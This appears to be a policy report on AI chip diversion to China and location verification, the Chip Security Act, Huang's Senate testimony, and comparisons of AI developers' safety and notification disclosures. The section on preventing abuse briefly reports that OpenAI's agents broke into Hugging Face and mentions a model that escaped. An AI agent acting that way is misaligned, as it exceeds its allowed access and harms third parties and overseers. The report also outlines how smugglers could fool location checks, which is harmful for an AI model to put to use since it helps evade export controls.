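Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, tell investors more about export rules, but mostly about what the rules cost them. In April 2025, the US government began requiring licences for chips that both companies sold to China. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion, and AMD of up to $800 million.

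AMD's annual reports have also long warned that its products pass from authorised distributors into the "gray market". AMD treats this mainly as a commercial problem, because unauthorised sellers undercut its prices and make demand hard to forecast. The warning covers both resale by discount dealers and diversion to Chinese military laboratories.

Securities filings are a poor source of information about diversion because companies write them to tell investors what matters financially. More than $1 billion of export-controlled Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). Nvidia's annual revenue is above $200 billion, so those chips would account for less than half a percent of it.

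### Google and Huawei

Google has mostly kept its AI chips, called TPUs, in its own data centres and rented out access to them. It therefore knows where most of them are, and its disclosures are largely those of a cloud provider. Google has begun putting TPUs in other companies' buildings, and as it does more of this, it will have to answer the same questions as Nvidia.

The main question about Huawei is how it got its chips. The United States has restricted exports to the company since 2019. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Huawei publishes general assurances that it follows export laws, but these do little to help anyone trace those chips. TSMC said in October 2024 that it had contacted the Commerce Department about the matter on its own initiative.

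### Warning signs and the duty to report

In May 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export rules, published guidance on spotting buyers who might divert AI chips. One warning sign is a customer founded after October 2022, when the main US restrictions began. Another is a data centre operator that cannot show it has enough power and cooling to run what it has ordered. BIS advised sellers to find out who owns the customer and have the customer certify how it will use the chips.

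Sellers would also catch some cases by questioning orders that don't fit the buyer's business. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

The guidance creates no new duties, but a seller that ignores it takes a risk. Under US export rules, a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and BIS can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoids the facts.

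The rules on telling the government are looser than many people might expect:

| Situation | What the company must or may do |
|---|---|
| It finds that it broke the export rules itself | It may report this, which usually lowers the penalty. Deliberate silence about a significant violation can raise the penalty |
| It suspects that a customer diverted chips | It may report this |
| It learns that something important it told BIS, for example in a licence application, is no longer true | It must notify BIS |
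| Its export licence requires reports | It must file them |
| It knows that someone exported particular chips illegally | It must not sell or service those chips without permission, but has no general duty to report them |

If a chip maker made a sale that needed no licence and later learned that the servers were in Shenzhen, it would have to refuse to repair them but generally would not have to disclose what it had learned.

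### How location verification works

BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers. One proposed remedy relies on the fact that signals take time to travel:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered.
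3. The server measures how long the round trip took.
4. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Suppose a company says its chips are in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore contacts one of them and gets a reply after 5 milliseconds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so with about 2.5 milliseconds for each direction, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

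If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres. It could be in Shenzhen, or in a Malaysian data centre with a slow connection. A slow reply alone doesn't show which, so someone would have to repeat the test, try a server elsewhere or send an inspector.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a machine near the server would be more effective. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, concedes that software-based checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter smugglers, who would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips to fill a large data centre.

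Smugglers could also keep the chips offline, and the only sign would be that the chips had stopped responding. The method cannot detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Singapore, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

### Nvidia's position on tracking and shut-off functions

Nvidia accepts monitoring software that customers choose to use, but opposes built-in controls that would let an outsider disable a chip. In an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, it argued that hackers could exploit any such control. China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, so Nvidia also needed to reassure customers.

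Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built an optional location check that relied partly on signal delay. A year later, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators that the company had deployed its Fleet Intelligence software "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". The software may help an honest operator notice a missing server, but a smuggler has a strong incentive not to install it.

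### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in both chambers in May 2025. The House's final version of the annual defence bill now includes it, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that a senior House Republican released that version on 8 December 2026 and that the House could vote on it within days.

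A June 2026 version of the Act gives a good idea of how it would work, though the December text may differ. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed that Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips within a year of enactment. The mechanism could be a location check, a periodic inspection or a trusted company's confirmation that no chips are missing. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The amendment would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or new hardware, but it does not clearly forbid either.

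The duty to report diversion became weaker between the original bill, as set out in Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and the June version:

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would Commerce have to impose a duty? | Yes, within 180 days | No, it "may" include one in its final rule |
| Who would report? | Holders of an export licence or other authorisation | Commerce would decide |
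| What would they report? | Credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had suffered tampering | Any failure of the mechanism to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including cases with evidence of tampering |
| How soon? | Promptly | After a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism |

The June version is broader in one respect, because a chip that merely stopped responding could be reportable. Under both versions, the reports would go to BIS. The June version would not require anyone to publish how many were made.

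Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so smugglers could prepare for them. US prosecutors alleged something similar in March 2026, when they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China. According to the indictment, the defendants used thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors.

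### What Huang told the Senate

Nvidia had long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Huang told reporters in May 2025. Two months later, after the Financial Times reported on smuggling, the company argued that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because it supported only authorised products.

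On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he had not acknowledged this publicly before. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

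Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, the Singapore-based customer that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. Huang had a relationship with one of its executives, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Huang testified that he never gave her sensitive information.

Huang also testified that he first learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to NPR. He knew about it when he made his denial in May 2025, at most about six weeks before Nvidia stopped selling to the company. An investigation is not proof, and Huang insisted that "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). But anyone who relied on the denial would not have known that the government suspected one of Nvidia's customers.

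He wrote in his defence that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. The legal test is broader, because awareness of a high probability of diversion can be enough, so what the government told Nvidia matters a great deal. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The Senate committee has also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

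Five days after the hearing, a court unsealed an indictment of Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Shao of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that they accuse Shao of doing so on Megaspeed's behalf. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

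In an earlier case, a Texas businessman pleaded guilty in 2025 over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said workers in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with a made-up company's. Both this case and the Super Micro case target intermediaries, and they suggest that a chip maker's sales records can look normal while its chips are on their way to China. The public has learned far more detail about diversion from these prosecutions than from the chip makers.

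### Should chip makers have to disclose more?

Chip makers have little commercial reason to look for diversion, since they get paid for smuggled chips too. They also hold information that the government needs. FDD Action argues that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling at its current scale unless companies have both the technology and the obligation to report it.

The companies and their allies object most strongly to tracking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that hackers could attack any channel a trusted server uses to query a chip. Nvidia makes a similar argument against kill switches. How serious the risk is depends on the method, since a surprise inspection adds no code to the chip.

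Another objection is that tracking may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The claim rests on Foster's account, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

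Foreign customers may also prefer a chip that does not report its location to an American company, which could help Huawei. This concern is more serious, and the June version of the Act would let Commerce waive the rules partly on such grounds. The companies also have a financial interest in the wider debate. Nvidia and AMD both lobbied the White House this year to remove or soften limits on chip sales to China in the defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

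These objections apply only weakly to reporting what a company already knows. Huang himself told senators that no company can stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia is committed to sharing information with the government. A chip maker could report suspected diversion to BIS privately and publish only a yearly total, which would avoid tipping off smugglers or damaging innocent customers' reputations. It would still have a reason not to look too hard for diversion, just as AI developers have a reason not to look too hard for incidents they must report. Location checks would reduce that problem, because a chip that stopped responding would leave a record even if nobody at the company wanted to find out.

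## What have comparisons of company disclosures found?

In 2023, the UK government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park, and researchers at the University of Cambridge assessed them. Four later comparisons are more useful now. They often disagree about the same company, mainly because they measure different things, and none focuses on preventing abuse or notifying authorities.

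The newest comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine developers on their safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about building their models and what happens after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept eight promises to the US government.

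| Comparison | What it scores | Evidence | What silence costs a company | Who gives the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices, on 37 indicators | Public material and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 | Each reviewer decides | Seven outside experts |
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure, on 100 indicators | Companies' own reports or, for six companies, the researchers' searches | The point | Mostly university researchers |
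| Stelling and colleagues | Promises in safety frameworks, on 65 criteria | The frameworks | The points | SaferAI's staff |
| Wang and colleagues | Evidence of keeping promises, on 30 indicators | Companies' own publications, up to the end of 2024 | The point | University researchers |

The four comparisons are not fully independent. The transparency index and the White House study share two authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, and the study's method comes from the index's first edition. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the evidence for them from SaferAI, but its own reviewers did the grading.

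### Promises to notify governments

One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators covers whether companies report serious incidents and dangerous capabilities to governments, other companies or the public. The institute's staff collected the evidence and passed it to the reviewers. Their entries on governments changed between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, as the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets show:

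| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pledged to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections | Describes how it identifies incidents and reports them by legal deadlines |
| OpenAI | Nothing found | Has no written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Google DeepMind | "Aims to share" information about a dangerous model | The same |
| Meta | Nothing found | Will give authorities summaries of risks from internal use, "as appropriate" |
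| xAI | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Mistral | No entry | Nothing found |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Chinese law requires them to report unlawful content and misuse | The same |

Anthropic and Meta both moved closer to promising only to obey the law. Anthropic replaced its voluntary pledge with a description of how it meets legal deadlines, and Meta's new promise closely resembles what California already requires of large developers.

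OpenAI's entry for 2026 comes from its answer to a question in the institute's survey about whether companies have a formal policy of notifying the authorities when a model exceeds the level of risk at which their own framework bars release, even if they never release the model. OpenAI answered that it has no such policy. That is more informative than silence, and OpenAI deserves credit for answering. xAI did not return the survey, and its entry of "no information found" hardly looks worse than OpenAI's.

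The Future of Life Institute then recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. It did not recommend this to Anthropic, which had dropped a similar commitment in February. Its advice to Anthropic focused on another promise the company had broken, which was to pause development if safeguards fell behind.

The evidence sheet also has gaps. It lists the document in which Anthropic explains how it will meet California's and the EU's reporting deadlines, but omits OpenAI's similar promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, which came out before the institute's cut-off date. It also omits the reference to contacting the police in xAI's 2025 framework. The staff may have thought these passages too weak to count, but "nothing found" still does not reliably mean that a company has published nothing.

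For the three Chinese companies, the sheet describes the law instead of the companies' own statements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that binding rules, including those on incident reporting, gave Chinese firms stronger accountability than Western ones on some indicators. But those rules mainly concern unlawful content, and the sheet does not show whether the companies obey them. The institute treats European law differently, leaving Mistral's entry under notification blank even though the company has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

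Z.ai gave the most specific answer about contact with officials, telling the institute in 2025 that it had a 24-hour communication protocol with government agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked this, and the 2026 reviewers gave Z.ai a D for information sharing.

Reviewers give each company one grade for information sharing, based on ten indicators they can weigh as they like, so notification is not graded separately. In July 2026, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D-. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether anyone at the company endorsed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence for now. Neither shows whether a company would report an accident.

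Notification has little effect on the overall grade. Information sharing is one of six domains, so if a reviewer weighed its ten indicators equally, each would make up a sixtieth of the total. A company that went from an F to an A on notification would gain about 0.07 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, so even that improvement by OpenAI would leave most of the gap.

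The indicator also combines reports about users with reports about a company's own failures. The evidence on OpenAI includes nine threat reports, most about hackers and propagandists who abused ChatGPT. These reports are useful, but a company could publish one every month without disclosing that its own model had escaped. The institute stopped collecting evidence about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the grades do not reflect how OpenAI handled that incident.

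### Preventing abuse

Developers are more open about their rules than about how people use their models, according to Wan and colleagues. In the 2024 edition of the transparency index, several companies explained for the first time how they enforce their usage policies. In 2025, US companies and signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about subjects such as usage policies. But usage and its effects were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with training data and computing power.

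The average score in the transparency index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Scores rose in 2024 partly because a change of method let companies submit information they had not published before. For 2025, the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14, so the fall in the average overstates how much companies reduced their disclosure. Among companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five and Google six, and harder indicators could explain drops of that size. They are less likely to explain all of Meta's loss of 29 points or Mistral's loss of 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before.

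Only a few of the White House promises relate to abuse. Companies agreed to share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, to empower their trust and safety teams, and to protect children. Wang and colleagues turned the information-sharing promise into four indicators: sharing with companies, sharing with governments, having a forum for sharing, and using it to share information about risks.

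OpenAI came first in that study with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. A company that failed all four indicators on sharing but passed the other 26 would score higher, at 87%, so the total is a poor guide to whether a company tells a government anything.

SaferAI scored companies' safety frameworks on criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so the scores are of limited use for judging how a company handles fraud or threats. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Cohere's framework emphasises risks in particular domains instead of focusing solely on catastrophes, which may partly explain why it scored lowest on SaferAI's criteria.

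Stelling and colleagues' criteria also cover sharing information with governments, but as one small part of risk governance. Governance is the area where companies could improve most by copying each other. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. The paper suggests that this is because governance can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas parts of AI risk analysis still need to be invented. A company can commit to notifying governments without any new research.

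The paper's more important finding for notification is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, and often do not make clear who makes the final decision. Google DeepMind's "aim to share" and Meta's "as appropriate" are just as hard to enforce.

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues examined how companies handle reporting users to the police, for which neither the White House study nor the Future of Life Institute has an indicator. OpenAI did best in their study and is relatively clear about when it reports its users, but it has no policy of notifying anyone about an unacceptably dangerous model.

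### Why the same company gets different verdicts

The results for individual companies can look contradictory:

| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Transparency (Wan and colleagues) | Safety practices (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83%, first of 16 | Middle group | C, second of nine |
| Anthropic | At least 60% | Middle group | C+, first |
| Google | At least 60% | Middle group | C, third |
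| Meta | At least 60% | Middle group | D+, fourth |
| IBM | Seventh at best | 95 out of 100, first | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Middle group | F, eighth |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 out of 100, joint last | F, seventh |

The results differ largely because each comparison counts something different as success. In the White House study, a company gets a point if its publications adequately document that it did what the indicator describes. The transparency index requires details, such as the five main sources of each type of training data, so OpenAI can do well on the first and only moderately on the second. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judge whether the practices are good enough, so a company that is open about a weak safety programme may still fail.

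A company's ranking can depend heavily on which subjects a study covers. IBM earned the highest score in the transparency index's history, but in the White House study it scored zero for protecting its models' weights and finished behind at least six other companies. The White House study was also based on older evidence, gathered independently, whereas IBM could submit a report written for the transparency index.

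How a comparison treats silence matters most for security and notification, because companies often have good reasons to keep quiet about both. Across the 16 companies, the average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have excellent security but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may lack the authority to reveal what they have shared with governments.

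A company that privately sends a government ten warnings a year but publishes nothing about them would get no point for sharing with governments. Another company that has never sent a warning might get the point for publishing a page about its close cooperation with officials.

Wang and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that the commitments were public, that many of these companies say they support transparency, and that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. These arguments support the study well as a test of openness, but less well as an answer to the question in the paper's title, because the companies had promised to make information public under only one of the eight commitments. A zero on any of the other seven shows a lack of evidence, so it would be unfair to call it a broken promise.

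SaferAI also gives no credit for practices that a company's framework leaves out, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained in its coverage of an earlier round of the ratings. This is more reasonable, because SaferAI is scoring the document itself. But a company would get no credit for notifying governments if it hadn't promised to, and could get full marks for a promise to notify them that it didn't keep.

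The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers decide how to treat a company's silence, and they did not all treat it the same way. In the domain that includes whistleblowing, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that no cases of retaliation had been reported at these companies. A lack of reported cases could reflect a healthy company or one where employees are afraid to complain.

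Companies that cooperate with these comparisons tend to score higher. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, and the four that did not took the bottom four. Companies that wrote their own reports for the transparency index also scored considerably higher than the rest. Answering questions may raise a company's score, or companies with more to show may be more willing to answer. Anthropic is an exception. The researchers had to collect its information themselves, but it still scored on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI did, and on others where OpenAI did not. One of the two it missed covered its policy on keeping and deleting data, which affects what data the police can later request.

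Scores also depend on who assigns them. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, using SaferAI's indicators, later gave it a B-, worth about two-thirds of an A, even though Anthropic had weakened some of its commitments in the meantime. The two scales differ, so a reader who saw only one of the marks could get the wrong impression.

SaferAI's scores are easier to check than the institute's. SaferAI published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores, although it acknowledges that the scoring is partly subjective. The institute published its evidence and average grades but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or were split. The institute's report also gives OpenAI a C on the scorecard but a C+ in the text.

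### Do members of the Frontier Model Forum behave alike?

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The transparency index covered all of these except Microsoft, and the five it covered ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

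They offer this as a hypothesis, and there are good reasons to be cautious about it. DeepSeek and Alibaba finished in the same middle group, although neither belonged to the Forum. The five members were also much further apart in 2023, when Meta and OpenAI were well above the average, Google and Anthropic were near it, and Amazon was well below it. If the members share an incentive to be average, it had not brought their scores together by then.

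Companies with similar totals can also disclose different things. Amazon's pattern of answers closely resembled Google's, and Anthropic's resembled OpenAI's, so the five companies look more like two pairs plus Meta than a single group.

In the White House study, the six Forum members took the top six places, each scoring at least 60% against an average of 53%. But all six were also among the first seven companies to sign the commitments, in July 2023. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the Forum from that of having had more time. Large companies also have more staff to write the documents that earn points.

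The Future of Life Institute found larger differences between the members. The four it covers took the top four places, but Anthropic's score of 2.66 was about twice Meta's 1.32. On sharing information with other companies, however, the institute gives the same paragraph of evidence for all four, describing a Forum agreement to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reported in February 2026 that members had successfully shared such information, but it did not disclose which companies had done so or what they had shared. Every member can cite the joint agreement, even if one company supplies most of the warnings.

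### How little the comparisons cover cloud services and chips

These comparisons assess companies almost entirely as AI developers, even when the companies also rent out computing power or sell chips. The Future of Life Institute grades Alibaba Cloud for its Qwen models, and grades Google DeepMind without examining Google's cloud business. The transparency index's nine indicators on computing cover matters such as the hardware and energy a developer used to build its own model, not the customers who rent machines from it.

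Nvidia was one of the 16 companies in the White House study. Wang and colleagues gave it and ten other companies 0% for protecting model weights. In Nvidia's case, they found no adequate public evidence of cybersecurity for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, or limits on which staff could access them. Forum members took the top six places, so Nvidia came seventh at best.

That zero is weak evidence against Nvidia, because the promise covered proprietary and unreleased weights and Nvidia mainly makes chips. Wang and colleagues say that some of the commitments suit some signatories badly, and they recommend separate ones for each layer of the supply chain. None of the 30 indicators covers whether Nvidia checks who buys its chips or tells the government about suspected diversion, so Nvidia could have scored 100% while smugglers were shipping its servers to China.

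Neither the transparency index nor the Future of Life Institute scored Microsoft as a cloud provider or otherwise, although the company describes in detail how it monitors the models it hosts.

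## How can published answers be made comparable?

Most existing scores of AI companies are based on documents that the companies wrote for other purposes, so researchers had to search those documents for answers to questions the companies had not been asked. Governments have tried putting the same questions to many companies instead. This has made the answers only somewhat easier to compare, because companies can answer the same question about different products, for different readers and at very different lengths.

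### The UK's nine areas

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records an early attempt to make answers comparable. Before the Bletchley Park summit, ministers asked leading AI companies to outline their policies in nine areas of safety, including preventing and monitoring misuse. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published answers, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push*.

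The government gave the companies topics to write about rather than precise questions. One company could describe its classifiers under misuse while another described its rules for banning users, and both would have met the request. That was enough for ministers, who wanted the policies to inform discussions at the summit, but it was less useful to anyone trying to find out when each company would contact the police.

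### The OECD's 39 questions

The G7 countries began a more ambitious attempt in 2023 with the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire based on the code. It has 39 questions in seven sections, which cover identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI-made content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. Organisations choose whether to take part, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

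By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026). Nine were Japanese and seven were American. The organisations ranged from Google and Microsoft to a preparatory school in South Korea.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. In an appendix, Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 pages, Amazon's at 23, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Length is a poor guide to substance. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, submitted 43 pages, more than Google or OpenAI, even though it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

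The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes a trial of a later version in which staff would confirm only that an organisation came from an eligible country, had answered every question and had supplied working links. Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list if its answers turn out to be false, but it would rely on others to discover this.

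### Two answers about misuse

One of the 39 questions is how an organisation shares "relevant information about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks, and misuse with others". Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers only by referring readers to the "Information Sharing on Risks and Threats" section of the company's website. Its answer to the next question, about sharing information on AI incidents, repeats the reference and adds that Anthropic has signed an information-sharing agreement as a member of the Frontier Model Forum. More than 30 of the report's 39 answers do little but direct readers elsewhere.

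OpenAI answered both questions more directly, but still loosely. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists direct contact with partners and customers, coordinated disclosure of security flaws, and "occasionally" blog posts. For incidents, it adds "Regulatory or legal disclosures, where required". The company did not specify which authorities it would tell, which incidents would count or how soon it would act, and neither answer mentions the police.

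OpenAI gave more information about notifying authorities in its answers to other questions. In an answer about working with others to reduce risk, it wrote that it reports confirmed child sexual abuse material to bodies such as NCMEC. In an answer about sharing the results of risk evaluations, it wrote that it shares some of what it learns about malicious use with "relevant authorities". Anyone who compared only the answers about misuse and incidents would have underestimated how much OpenAI tells the authorities.

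Published answers are hard to compare partly because the question covers four kinds of problem and every possible recipient. A company can therefore answer truthfully by describing only how it emails its customers.

Anthropic's links cause a different problem, because the company can change the linked page, *Voluntary Commitments*, at any time. A reader who follows a link from the 2025 report in 2027 may find the 2027 policy. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the report, even if that means copying text from their own websites.

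### What flexibility costs

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 survey responses. Researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation, so the survey is better evidence of what readers want than of what companies think. About half the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

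The study's main finding is that flexible reporting makes it easier for organisations to take part but harder to compare them. The OECD set no page limit and let each organisation choose what to write about. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole organisation, one focused on particular models, and ten did both. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), and the rest took a mixed or different approach.

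Most organisations also did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or testing. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or results. Many of the questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer without explaining how it does X or how well.

Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and relied on documents they had already published. This is not very surprising, since a company with a large legal department knows that any new statement may be used in a lawsuit, though Bogen and colleagues call it a paradox.

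*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes interviews with people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, seven of them Japanese and four American. The organisations were often unsure what the OECD wanted, and some did not know whether to describe one model or the whole company. They also wrote for different readers, including regulators, business customers, the general public and their own colleagues. Words such as "safety" and "quality" meant different things in different reports.

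At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented criteria and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple scores could discourage companies from taking part, and that reporting should earn a company credit for openness.

This worry is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, because a company that expects a low score can stay away. But companies also have reason to oppose comparison because it might expose gaps in their practices, as Bogen and colleagues point out. Outsiders already score many of these companies without asking permission. The objection is also much stronger against a single overall score than against a table of each company's answers to the same question. Such a table lets a small Japanese telecoms company explain why a question does not apply to it.

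### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it is simpler and more structured, covers AI agents, and has separate routes for model developers, application developers and deployers. The separate routes address one of the main causes of confusion in the first round, but they do not obviously suit a company that rents out bare machines or sells chips.

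Microsoft said it contributed to the informal task force that developed the new version. It also argued that nobody can properly assess progress if each organisation measures it differently, IT Brief Australia reported.

More than 50 organisations pledged to complete the new version, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Between 2 October and 19 November 2026, the OECD published 35 reports, but only about 20 came from organisations that had pledged. This is how the main companies stood on 19 November, according to the OECD's lists:

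| Company | Reported in 2025? | Reported in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, without appearing on the list of pledges |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently |
| Amazon | Yes, in October | No, despite a pledge |
| Mistral | No | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta | No | No |
| Nvidia and AMD | No | No |

Neither Meta nor Mistral has reported, and unfamiliarity with the original framework does not explain this, because both helped shape it. Amazon's gap is less serious because its last report was only a few weeks over a year old.

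The absence of Nvidia and AMD matters more for comparing chip makers. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but the questionnaire is about AI systems, and none of its original 39 questions concerns who buys a company's chips or where the chips go.

Version 2.0 may make the answers easier to compare, but the OECD still does not review or verify reports before it publishes them.

### Fixed templates

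The EU took a stricter approach. Companies that must publish transparency reports under its Digital Services Act enter their figures in spreadsheets with the same fields for everyone. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how the company filled in its spreadsheets.

The templates solve several problems with the OECD's questionnaire. The spreadsheets are the authoritative record and prevail over OpenAI's covering letter. OpenAI leaves a field blank if it does not apply and enters a zero if it applies but nothing happened. The company can publish corrected versions, and the data must stay public for at least five years.

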